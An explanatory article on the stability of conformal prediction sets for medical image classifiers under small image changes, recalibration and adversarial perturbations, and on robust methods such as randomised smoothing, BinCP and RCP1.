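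Set size shows how much information the sets add. For the lung biopsy site, an average set contains the model's top answer and 1.55 of the other two classes. Choosing those extra classes at random would still include the true class in about 78% of misclassified cases, compared with 87.3% for the method. For breast cancer subtype, the figures are about 33% for random choice and 72.6% for the method. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because misclassified cases probably have larger sets than average, but the breast subtype sets clearly narrow the choice.

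One patient in the study shows how a prediction set could help a clinician. The model gave a score of 0.368 to a breast cancer subtype with low levels of the protein HER2 and 0.364 to the true subtype, which is HER2-negative. The top answer alone would have wrongly suggested that the patient was eligible for a drug that targets HER2. The prediction set contained both subtypes and "indeterminate", excluding only triple-negative cancer from the four possible answers. This result would prompt further testing before treatment.

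## Why a small change to the image changes the prediction set

A slight rotation can remove a diagnosis from a prediction set if that diagnosis was already close to the threshold. Suppose someone rotates the chest X-ray from the opening example by two degrees, and no class score moves by more than 0.03. The nonconformity score is one minus the class score and the threshold is 0.89, so the set contains every class that scores at least 0.11:

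| Class | Score before | Score after | Size of change | Distance from 0.11 before | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.41 | Before and after |
| Infiltrate | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.16 | Before and after |
| Atelectasis | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Only before |
| Pneumonia | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Neither |
| No finding | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | Neither |

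Effusion remains the top class, and its score rises a little. A clinician who sees only the top diagnosis would notice no difference, but one who sees the set would find that atelectasis is no longer in it. If the patient has atelectasis, the rotation has removed the correct diagnosis from the set.

### The margin and the cut-off

The top class changes only if another class overtakes it. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove how large a change this requires. Let $\gamma$ be the logit margin, the gap between the logit of the top class $t$ and the next highest logit, and let $\Delta_j$ be the amount by which the alteration changes the logit of class $j$. If class $j$ overtakes class $t$, it must make up a gap of at least $\gamma$, so

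$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_t \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_t| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of the logit change, the square root of the sum of all the squared $\Delta_j$. The last step holds because two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ never add up to more than $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and the changes in the other logits can only add to the length. No constant smaller than $\sqrt{2}$ would work. The two sides are equal when the top logit falls by exactly the margin's half, one rival rises by the same amount, and the other logits stay where they are.

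A change of this length makes a flip possible but does not guarantee one. In the example, the margin is 2.85 − 2.20 = 0.65. Logits of 2.91, 2.27, 1.20, 0.29 and −0.41 would produce the scores after the rotation. With these logits, the length of the change is 0.61, and $\sqrt{2}$ times this is 0.86, which exceeds the margin. The tighter expression in the middle does rule out a flip, because the top logit moved by 0.06 and no other moved by more than 0.41, for a total of 0.47, which is below the margin. Effusion's lead over infiltrate shrank only from 0.65 to 0.64.

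A prediction set changes under a different condition. For a nonconformity score $s$ and a threshold $q$, class $y$ can enter or leave the set only if

$$|s(x', y) - s(x, y)| \ge |q - s(x, y)|,$$

where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. The class's score has to move at least as far as its distance from the threshold, and in the right direction. Atelectasis moved by 0.02 and had only 0.01 to go.

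The top class depends on the gap between the two highest probabilities, while the set depends on how far each class is from the threshold for inclusion. The set can therefore change while the top class stays the same, as happens here. If a rotation instead gave infiltrate 0.41 and effusion 0.40, infiltrate would become the top diagnosis, but both findings would stay in the set.

Kalita and Singh also turn their bound into a test that needs only the unaltered version of a new image. They alter a sample of unlabelled images, compute $\sqrt{2}$ times the longest logit change for each, and set a threshold on these values as in split conformal prediction. If a new image's margin exceeds this threshold, the test certifies that six mild alterations will leave its top class unchanged. At an error rate of 5%, it certified 23% of images on average over 84 runs, and in the worst run only 0.3% of images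 were certified but changed top class anyway. But for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it certified only 1.2% of images. The certificate also covers only the top class, so a certified image's prediction set could still lose atelectasis.

### The same rotation under cumulative scoring

The choice of nonconformity score can affect whether the set changes. APS adds up class scores from highest to lowest. Without its random term, the totals for the five findings are 0.52, 0.79, 0.91, 0.97 and 1.00 before the rotation and 0.55, 0.84, 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00 after it. With a threshold of 0.95, the set contains effusion, infiltrate and atelectasis both times. But cumulative scoring is not always more stable. The total for atelectasis rose by 0.03, and atelectasis stayed in the set only because its total had been 0.04 below the threshold. With a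 threshold of 0.93, the rotation would have removed it.

Cumulative scores can also jump when two classes swap ranks. In an invented example, an X-ray has scores of 0.55 for effusion, 0.20 for infiltrate and 0.19 for atelectasis. The cumulative scores are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.94, so a threshold of 0.90 gives a set of effusion and infiltrate. If a slight change to the image reverses the 0.20 and the 0.19, infiltrate's cumulative score jumps from 0.75 to 0.94 and the set becomes effusion and atelectasis. A change of 0.01 has replaced one diagnosis with another without changing the size of the set. If the method instead used one minus the class score and kept every class scoring at least 0.11, all three findings would have stayed in the set.

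With hundreds of classes, cumulative scoring also depends on many tiny scores that the network estimates poorly, because a class's total equals one minus the combined score of all the classes ranked below it. Shanmugam and colleagues attribute the large size of APS sets to these noisy estimates. The noise probably also makes the sets less stable, since a small change to the image that disturbs hundreds of small scores can shift totals that are near the threshold.

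### Why long lists change more often

For a small change in the logits, the softmax formula gives

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}),$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average logit change, weighted by the class scores. Each class score therefore moves roughly in proportion to its own size. A score of 0.12 may move by 0.02, while a score of 0.0012 moves by 0.0002, and what matters is the percentage by which a class clears or misses the cut-off.

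In the five-finding example, each score is about half the one above it, so at most one or two classes can be close to any cut-off. With 1,000 classes, the scores far down the list are much closer together. If neighbouring scores differ by 5%, about four classes on each side lie within 20% of the cut-off. If each of these eight independently has a 15% chance of crossing the cut-off after an alteration, the chance that at least one crosses is $1 - 0.85^8$, or 73%. With only one class near the cut-off, the chance of a crossing would be 15%.

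A stricter coverage target moves the cut-off further down the ranked list of classes. In Shanmugam and colleagues' baseline tests on ImageNet, RAPS sets contained 2.5 classes on average at a 90% target, 5.6 at 95% and 37.8 at 99%. Each extra percentage point of coverage added an average of about 0.6 classes between 90% and 95%, and about 8 between 95% and 99%.

### What the flip experiment measured

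In the best-known measurement of unstable sets, Shanmugam and colleagues found that a left-right flip changed the set size for 75% of ImageNet images. They measured this under the same conditions, with 1,000 classes and a 99% target. The 75% figure appears only in the paper's introduction. Neither the paper nor its supplement states which network and nonconformity score produced it, or whether the random number in the score stayed the same for both versions of an image.

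Set size is also a crude measure of stability. A better one is overlap, the number of classes in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Four invented cases show how the two measures can disagree:

| Set for the original image | Set for the altered image | Size changed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 classes | The same without one class | Yes | 97% |
| 38 classes | 38 classes, ten of them new | No | 58% |
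| 3 classes | The same without one class | Yes | 67% |
| 1 class | 1 class, a different one | No | 0% |

The 75% therefore gives no indication of how much the sets changed.

MIT's announcement goes further and claims that slightly rotating an image can yield "entirely different sets." Coverage limits how often this can happen. Two sets with no class in common cannot both contain the true class, so at least one of them must be a miss:

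$$P(\text{no shared class}) \le P(Y \notin C(X)) + P(Y \notin C(X')).$$

If coverage is 99% on both the original and the altered images, at most 2% of images can receive two sets with no class in common. If the alteration lowers coverage to 95%, the limit rises to 6%. Developers commonly train ImageNet networks on flipped copies, so coverage on the flipped images was probably close to the target, which would make nearly all of the 75% partial changes.

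The limit is weaker for medical tasks with a 90% target, where it is 20% even if the alteration does not reduce coverage. A complete change is also easier when the sets are small. A set that contains only effusion changes completely if infiltrate replaces it, whereas a set of 38 classes would have to lose all 38. The change that MIT's phrase describes is therefore possible, but the flip experiment does not show that complete changes are common, and no study appears to have measured how much the sets for original and rotated images overlap.

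### Changes without any change to the image

Some of the 75% may be due to chance. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the random number in APS affects only one class, at the boundary of the set. APS always includes the classes ranked above it and leaves out those below. If the boundary class is included with probability $b$, two runs on the same image give different sets with probability $2b(1-b)$. This is at most one half, and it averages one third if $b$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

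Chance alone could therefore have changed at most half of the sets in the flip experiment. Because 75% changed, the flip itself must have contributed, but how much is unknown.

The random number brings coverage to exactly the target, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, but it is hard to justify in diagnosis because two patients with identical health data can get different lists of possible diagnoses. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) argues that this should not happen. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) describes a similar drawback in a newer method that adds random noise on every run, and suggests fixing the random seed or combining several runs.

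One repair is to drop the random number and add up whole class scores, which *Conformal Prediction* (2024), a paper on graph data, describes as the version in popular textbooks. This makes APS repeatable but enlarges its sets. Another is to compute the number from the image file itself, which keeps the sets small and gives the same file the same answer every time. But a rotated or recompressed X-ray is a different file, so it gets a different number, and the boundary class may change for that reason alone.

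### Why networks react to shifts and rotations

The distance from the cut-off determines which sets are at risk, but it does not explain why a harmless alteration moves the logits at all. For small shifts, much of the cause lies in how convolutional networks discard detail. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so moving the image by one pixel simply moves the layer's output by one pixel. The network then *downsamples* that output to save computation, for instance by keeping every second value. Which values it keeps depends on where the pattern happens to fall:

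| | Filter output | Positions 1, 3 and 5 | Positions 1, 3 and 5 after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 |

Without blurring, the shift makes the detected pattern disappear from the next layer. The last column shows the result of blurring first, which replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The pattern then remains after the shift, and its total stays at 4.

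*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) proposed this kind of blurring, a standard step in signal processing that network designers had mostly left out. Simply inserting the blur made networks less accurate, but integrating it with the existing layers raised ImageNet accuracy for several common designs and made their outputs more stable.

Blurring reduces the problem without removing it. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) cites a finding by Azulay and Weiss that a one-pixel shift can change a network's output with 30% probability. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), a one-pixel shift still changed the predictions of networks with blurring about 15% of the time when objects appeared at a different size from those in training. These networks were stable on images similar to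 the training data, but on atypical images the chance of a change reached 20%. Their stability came largely from the training examples rather than the design, so predictions may be less stable for an unusual X-ray than for a typical one.

Later designs build in some stability. The 2020 paper reports a network whose classifications stay the same under every shift it tested, with no loss of accuracy. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that designs of this type are invariant only to circular shifts by whole pixels, where pixels that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. Its own design also handles shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Neither guarantee covers a patient moving between two X-rays, because the movement brings new tissue into view at the edge of the image.

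Standard convolution has no comparable protection against rotation. A filter that responds to a horizontal edge responds less to a tilted one, so the network has to learn from examples that both belong to the same object. *CP$^2$* (2025) shows how narrowly such learning can apply. It compares networks trained on upright photographs with networks that also saw turned copies, using small everyday images and a coverage target of 95%:

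| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright only | Upright | 92.8% | 1.06 |
| Upright only | Turned by multiples of 90° | 52.5% | 5.17 |
| Upright only | Turned by multiples of 45° | 45.4% | 6.19 |
| With copies turned by 90° | Upright | 88.1% | 1.30 |
| With copies turned by 90° | Turned by multiples of 90° | 87.8% | 1.31 |
| With copies turned by 90° | Turned by multiples of 45° | 70.6% | 4.08 |

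Training on quarter turns protected the network against quarter turns but only partly against eighth turns, and it lowered accuracy on upright images by almost five points. These rotations are far larger than the tilt of an ordinary X-ray, so the size of the effect does not apply there. The prediction sets grew to make up for the lost accuracy, and coverage stayed between 94.5% and 95.3% in all six rows, evidently because the calibration images were turned in the same way as the test images.

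### Tests on medical images

Kalita and Singh applied six mild alterations to retinal scans and to three collections of everyday images. Their main test used four convolutional networks that had learned from ImageNet, with only the final layer trained on each new task. The table gives the percentage of images whose top class changed:

| Alteration | Retinal scans (28 × 28 pixels) | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | STL-10 objects (96 × 96) | Intel scenes (150 × 150) |
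|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 1% of the brightness range | 21.9 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Slight blur | 14.9 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Brightness up 10% | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Contrast up 10% | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 2.3 | 21.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Rotation by 2° | 0.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Noise too weak for most people to notice changed the top diagnosis for more than a fifth of the retinal scans. JPEG compression affected the scans far less than it affected CIFAR-10 images, so a hospital cannot use tests on everyday photographs to predict which alterations will change a medical classifier's predictions. It also cannot rely on how much an alteration changes the pixels, because on CIFAR-10, compression altered the pixels about half as much as brightening did but changed nearly eight times as many predictions.

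The result for rotation is zero because the rotated image was identical to the original, so it is not a sign of stability. In an image 28 pixels wide, a rotation of two degrees moves no pixel by more than half a pixel in either direction, and the software filled each position with the nearest original pixel.

These results are a poor guide to clinical products. A full-size retinal scan has hundreds of times as many pixels as the ones tested, and the four networks were right on only 62 to 65% of the scans. Kalita and Singh checked that a sample of altered everyday images still showed the same object, but they did not check the scans, where blurring might erase a small sign of disease. They also counted changes in the top class, which can be more or less frequent than changes in a prediction set.

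Better training did not reliably make the models less sensitive to alterations. When Kalita and Singh retrained all the weights of MobileNetV2 on retinal scans, its accuracy rose from 65% to 74%, but the share of alterations that changed its top class also rose, from 8% to 19%. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans reached 75% accuracy, and just 5% of alterations changed its top class. Vision transformers with a newly trained final layer were about as sensitive as the convolutional networks.

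A second photograph of the same lesion is a harder test than any of these, because the angle, lighting, distance and focus all change together. Olsson and colleagues came closer to this test when they compared the same biopsy slides on two makes of scanner. The sets missed the true class more often on the unfamiliar scanner, so some slides must have received different sets from the two machines, but the error rates don't show how many. A direct test would be to photograph each lesion twice within minutes, keep the network and threshold fixed, and report how much the two sets overlap.

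### Correct coverage with unstable sets

These changes can occur without violating the coverage guarantee, which concerns only how often the set contains the true class. For example, a program could ignore the X-ray and return all five findings on a random 90% of requests and an empty set on the rest. Its coverage would be exactly 90%, but if a clinician submitted the same X-ray twice, the two sets would differ 18% of the time.

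Real classifiers are less erratic, but the coverage guarantee still allows their prediction sets to change considerably. With a 90% target, the sets for 100 upright X-rays might miss the true diagnosis for ten patients, and the sets for slightly rotated versions might miss it for ten others. Coverage is 90% both times, but for 20 patients, the angle of the X-ray determines whether the set includes the true diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses can enter or leave a set even more freely, because they don't affect coverage.

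If the calibration images include the usual range of slightly tilted X-rays, the guarantee already allows for the tilt. But it is an average over patients and imaging angles, so it may not hold for the single image a clinician has, of one patient at one angle.

Unstable prediction sets are probably concentrated among difficult images. Jang and Lee (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, added slight noise to ImageNet images and measured how much the class scores changed. For all four networks they plotted, the true class generally ranked lower on images whose scores changed more. They did not compare the prediction sets themselves.

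The softmax formula explains part of this pattern. In a two-class problem, lowering the top logit by 0.4 reduces a top score of 0.99 only to 0.985, but reduces a score of 0.50 to 0.40. Kalita and Singh found that the length of the logit change was almost unrelated to the margin, so the images that flipped were mostly those with small margins. A set is therefore most likely to change when the top scores are close, which is also when a clinician has most reason to consult it.

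### Another calibration set

Recalibrating the threshold on different images can also change a patient's set. If the new threshold is 0.87 instead of 0.89, the cut-off rises from 0.11 to 0.13, and atelectasis drops out of the set for the original, unrotated X-ray. Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026) prove in *Replicable Conformal Prediction* that two independent calibrations never give the same threshold when the nonconformity scores vary continuously. Two hospitals that buy the same network and calibrate it on their own patients will therefore have slightly different classifiers.

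Papamichalis and colleagues measured the effect of recalibration on ImageNet with class scores from a ResNet-50. Two calibrations gave identical sets for 65% of the images, or 87% without the randomness in the score. Recalibration alone therefore changed 13% of the sets, and the randomness accounted for much of the remaining difference. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 75% for flipped images, because they count any change in membership and evidently refer to a coverage target of 90%.

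Altering an image can replace one class in its prediction set with another, which recalibrating the threshold alone cannot do. As long as the network and the score stay the same and the score has no random part, a higher threshold can only add classes and a lower one can only remove them. So if effusion and infiltrate become effusion and atelectasis, a new threshold cannot be the only cause.

To make separate calibrations give the same threshold, Papamichalis and colleagues round each threshold up to the next point on a shared grid. Thresholds of 0.887 and 0.893 might both become 0.90. Coverage cannot fall, because a higher threshold only adds classes. On ImageNet, two calibrations then gave exactly the same threshold 87% of the time, but the sets were 17% larger. The increase is far larger for small hospitals. On heart disease records from four hospitals, with roughly 120 to 200 patients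 for calibration, the rounded sets contained 1.7 to 1.9 of the two possible answers on average. Rounding also does not stabilize the prediction set for the rotated X-ray, because a class score can cross a shared threshold as easily as any other.

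## Prediction sets guaranteed against worst-case changes

A slight rotation can accidentally push the true diagnosis out of a prediction set. An attacker can try to cause the same error deliberately by searching for the pixel changes that most raise the true class's nonconformity score. *Robust* prediction sets still contain the true class at the chosen rate whatever changes the attacker picks, as long as they stay below a stated size. This guarantee makes the sets larger, and it covers only changes far smaller than a flip or a rotation.

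### Why an attack defeats ordinary conformal prediction

The coverage guarantee requires that the new image's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. An attacker alters only the new image, not the calibration images. With 99 calibration images and the threshold at the 90th smallest score, raising the true class's score from rank 60 to rank 95 removes that class from the prediction set. If the attacker can do this to most images, the new score nearly always ranks near the top, and the images are no longer exchangeable. Random noise added in the same way to the calibration images and the new image would not break the guarantee, because the new score would still be equally likely to take any rank.

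In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) attacked a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and coverage fell to about 30% against a target of 90%. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found that coverage fell close to zero even for very small changes. Neither paper tested medical images.

Most of this research measures a change by its *pixel distance*, the square root of the sum of squared changes in all pixel values, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The radius $r$ is the largest distance the guarantee covers. With a radius of 0.25, the guarantee covers an attacker who changes one pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, or every pixel of a 224 by 224 grey image by about 0.1% of the range.

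### How noise limits the movement of a class score

*Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and averages the class scores. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two images that are close together produce noisy copies that largely overlap, so their averaged scores must be similar, however erratic the network itself is. If a class has an averaged score of $p$, its averaged score $p'$ on any image within distance $r$ satisfies

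$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \le p' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula describes the worst possible network, one that scores pneumonia as 1 on one side of a flat boundary and as 0 on the other. An averaged score of 0.06 means that 6% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, so the image is 1.55 standard deviations of the noise away from it. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that is a distance of 0.78. If an attacker moves the image 0.25 straight towards the boundary, the distance falls to 0.53, or 1.05 standard deviations. Now 14.6% of the copies cross, which raises the averaged score to 0.146, the highest that a move of this size can produce in any network that starts at 0.06.

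Suppose that the class scores of the chest X-ray in the opening example are such averages, and that the cut-off for joining the set is still 0.11. The software can't know whether someone has altered the image, so it works out the range of scores that the original could have had:

| Class | Averaged score | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Ordinary set | Robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.52 | 0.326 | 0.709 | Yes | Yes |
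| Infiltrate | 0.27 | 0.133 | 0.455 | Yes | Yes |
| Atelectasis | 0.12 | 0.047 | 0.250 | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.146 | No | Yes |
| No finding | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.084 | No | No |

Pneumonia could have scored up to 0.146 on the original image, which is above the cut-off, so it must be added to the set, which grows from three findings to four. The robust guarantee follows from the ordinary one, because the true class reaches the cut-off on the unaltered image in at least 90% of cases. Whenever it does, its highest possible score does too, so the robust set includes it.

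As with ordinary prediction sets, the guarantee concerns only whether the set contains the true class, so two altered versions of the same X-ray can still receive different robust sets.

### The first robust method and the error in it

Gendler and colleagues introduced this approach as *randomly smoothed conformal prediction* (RSCP). They raise the threshold once instead of using a range for every class. They convert the averaged nonconformity scores with $\Phi^{-1}$ and add $r/\sigma$ to the threshold on that scale. The threshold of 0.89 becomes 1.23, adding 0.5 gives 1.73, and converting back gives 0.958. Every class with a score of at least 0.042 then enters the set, which contains the same four findings as before. RSCP kept coverage at the target, with slightly larger sets, under the attack that had cut ordinary coverage to 30%.

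If a hospital uses averaged scores, it can also use the same calculation to find how far an attack could lower the coverage of its existing sets. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 on the converted scale gives 0.766. If 78 of the 99 calibration images have a true-class nonconformity score at or below 0.766, coverage under attack cannot fall below 78%. The hospital could decide that this is good enough and keep its existing sets.

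The guarantee holds for the exact average over all possible noise, but the software can only estimate that average from a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on the estimation error to future work. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) argue that without such a bound the guarantee is invalid in practice, even though the method works well in tests. The error is hard to bound because the threshold depends on every calibration image, so all the estimates must stay within their limits at once. If each of 10,000 estimates independently has a 99.9% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 22,000.

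Yan and colleagues avoid this by using the estimate itself as the nonconformity score. Since the software estimates the calibration scores and the new score in the same way, they remain exchangeable. Only two errors then need an allowance, one for the new image as it was and one for the altered version. For $N$ noisy copies and a failure probability of $\beta$, each allowance is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

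With their settings of 256 copies and $\beta = 0.001$, the allowance is 0.116. In the chest X-ray example, this alone would raise the threshold from 0.89 to 1.006. No score can exceed 1, so the set would include every finding. In their experiments, the corrected method also returned every class, all 10 for CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 for ImageNet.

Their main fix reshapes the scores before averaging them. It replaces each score with its rank among the scores of 500 further labelled images, then applies a steep S-shaped curve that leaves few scores near the threshold, so raising the threshold admits fewer extra classes. The average set shrank to 2.3 classes on CIFAR-10, and to 59 on ImageNet when the researchers also used a tighter error allowance. Using 4,096 copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average further, to 1.8 classes.

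### From thousands of model runs to one

Each noisy copy requires a separate run of the network, so later work has tried to get useful sets from fewer copies. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduced tighter bounds that use the whole spread of scores over the copies, whereas RSCP uses only their average. But according to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, the method's sets grow sharply with fewer than 2,000 copies, and on ImageNet with a 90% target it returned every class even with 2,000.

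Their own method, BinCP, converts the scores to yes-or-no results. For each noisy copy of an image, it records whether a class's score reaches a cut-off, and it includes the class in the prediction set if at least 60% of the copies reach it. BinCP chooses the cut-off so that the true class would pass this test for 90% of the calibration images. To protect against attack, it lowers the required share of copies. With $r/\sigma = 0.5$, the share falls from 60% to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.60) - 0.5)$, or about 40%. BinCP does this calculation once for all images, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test image. Yes-or-no results also allow a smaller margin for sampling error, so about 150 copies of each image are enough on CIFAR-10.

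*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, which adds noise only once to each calibration image and once to the new image, and otherwise follows the ordinary procedure. RCP1 applies the bound to the coverage itself. If coverage on noisy images is 90%, an attack with $r/\sigma = 0.5$ can reduce it to 78% at worst, so RCP1 calibrates for 96.3% to keep 90% under attack.

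The methods give similar results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 0.12, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and a 90% target:

| Method | Model runs per image | Average set size (of 10 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP, corrected | 256 | 10 |
| RSCP, corrected, with reshaped scores | 256 | 2.3 |
| BinCP | 150 | 2.5 |
| BinCP | 50 | 3.6 |
| RCP1 | 1 | 2.6 |

The first two rows come from a different paper than the other three, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that BinCP outperforms corrected RSCP in a direct comparison.

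Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that, for 5,000 ImageNet images and a large vision transformer, RCP1 needs under three minutes on one processor, while BinCP with 128 copies needs nearly six hours. But RCP1's sets grow quickly as the radius increases. On ImageNet, they averaged 14 classes at a radius of 0.06, 34 at 0.25 and 98 at 0.50. At 0.25, only 29% of the sets had five classes or fewer.

At still larger radii, RCP1 can need more calibration images than are available. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 0.37 means calibrating for 99.7% coverage, which requires about 350 images. The study used about 205, which is apparently why RCP1 returned all ten classes. BinCP with 150 copies returned about 3.9 classes at that radius. A hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays would face the same limit.

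RCP1's sets depend on one draw of noise, so they can differ between runs, as APS sets can. The researchers found that they varied considerably more than BinCP's sets. Computing the noise from the image file would make an ordinary randomised set repeatable, but it is not safe for RCP1. The guarantee holds only on average over fresh noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can design the change to the image around it.

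### Limits computed from the network itself

Two other approaches, verification and Lipschitz networks, need no noise. Verification starts from the permitted range of each pixel and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer, up to the class scores. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds prediction sets from such ranges. Lipschitz networks are designed so that the scores can never change by more than a fixed multiple of the pixel distance. Massena and colleagues proposed using them for robust prediction sets in 2025, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski compare that work with RCP1.

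Both approaches can give the same image the same set every time, which suits a clinic better than sets that vary with random noise. But verification needs access to the network's weights, which a company may not disclose, and Lipschitz limits require a network of a particular design. The published radii are also about a tenth of those used with smoothing methods, 0.02 compared with 0.25. At 0.02, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that BinCP's sets are half the size of the verified ones. RCP1 also produced smaller sets than either approach on CIFAR-10, but part of that advantage may come from using a better network, a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy on unaltered images.

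### A cheaper certificate for the top class

A *certificate* for a single answer guarantees that no change within the radius alters the top class. Randomised smoothing can provide one, but it takes about 2,000 model runs per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of those runs with a check that adds noise to the image once and accepts the top class if its score exceeds a threshold.

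To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that fail it can lead to a false approval, so they choose a threshold at which the check rarely approves those. The user sets a limit on false approvals, here 5% of all images. With a radius of 0.14 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise bound tightens the limit during calibration to 2.7%. On ImageNet the results were:

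| Method | Model runs per image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 2,000 | 70.06% |
| Quick check alone | 51 | 56.11% |
| Quick check, then the full certificate if it rejects | 829 | 72.35% |

Of the 51 runs, 50 determine the top class by majority vote and one performs the check. The combined procedure certifies slightly more images than the full certificate because it accepts some that the full certificate would reject.

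Like Kalita and Singh's test for mild alterations, the quick check protects only the top class, not a prediction set. Its guaranteed 5% limit is also an average over all images, so if the check approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved answers could be ones an attacker has changed. For a rare class the rate can be higher. The researchers recommend the method for uses that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing large datasets. They also suggest using it to decide which images need the full certificate, which would suit a hospital better than relying on the quick check alone.

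### A small rotation is a large pixel distance

These guarantees do not cover the changes that raised concern about unstable sets, such as the flip that altered set size for 75% of ImageNet images. Pixel distance adds up small changes over the whole image. If a slight rotation changes the typical pixel of a 224 by 224 grey X-ray by 1% of the brightness range, the distance is 0.01 × 224, or 2.24, which is nine times the radius of 0.25. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it would be 41 times the radius. A flip changes many pixels by much more than 1%.

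Raising the radius to 2.24 would make the sets useless. With $\sigma = 0.5$, even "no finding", which scored 0.03, could have scored up to 0.995 on the original, so every set would include all five findings. Raising $\sigma$ in proportion would keep the sets small in theory, but the noise would be more than four times the brightness range and would hide the anatomy.

Even rounding pixel values can change an image by more than the guarantee's radius. X-ray detectors usually record thousands of grey levels, and many programs reduce these to 256. The distance between the original and rounded images is typically 0.25 for a 224 by 224 image and 1.16 for a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

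The same calculation can be applied to rotations instead of pixel changes. Suppose the software averages the class scores over random rotations with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. A tilt of 2 degrees then gives $r/\sigma = 0.5$, and pneumonia's score of 0.06 could again have been at most 0.146. This assumes that two successive rotations equal one rotation by the combined angle, which is only approximately true on a grid of pixels because the software has to fill in values between pixels and the corners leave the frame. A strict guarantee must also allow for these errors. It would cover only rotations, so it would not hold if the patient also breathed in more deeply for the second X-ray.

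A left-right flip is easier to handle because the image has only two versions. The software can compute an ordinary set for the image and another for its mirror image, then return every class that appears in either, though this again makes the list longer. One of the two versions is the original, so coverage stays at or above the target. If the score has no random part, the combined set is also the same whichever version the clinician submits.

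### Whether a clinic needs the guarantee

The strongest reason to want a worst-case guarantee is that some people could profit from a wrong diagnosis. A clinic paid per procedure, for example, might alter images before an insurer's software checks them. Defences built against known attacks tend to fail against new ones, whereas a worst-case guarantee holds for every change within the radius. It also covers unforeseen accidents, such as a faulty image converter, as long as the resulting changes stay within that radius.

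But an attacker can exceed the radius with a change that a radiologist would probably not see. Noise of 1% of the brightness range is too weak for most people to notice, yet on a 224 by 224 grey X-ray its pixel distance is typically 2.24, which is far outside the guarantee.

In *Position*, which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to certificates for single answers. Such a certificate establishes that the answer would stay the same for all nearby images, but not that the answer is right or the image is genuine. If someone has already altered an X-ray so that the network firmly reports "no finding", that wrong answer can receive a certificate too. Cullen and colleagues' extreme example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with a constant probability of 0.75. Every answer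 it gave would receive a certificate, but its accuracy would be low.

This objection is weaker against robust prediction sets. The calibration images have labels, so the guarantee concerns the true class and holds even for images that an attacker has already altered, as long as the change is within the radius. The set still doesn't show whether anyone has altered the image.

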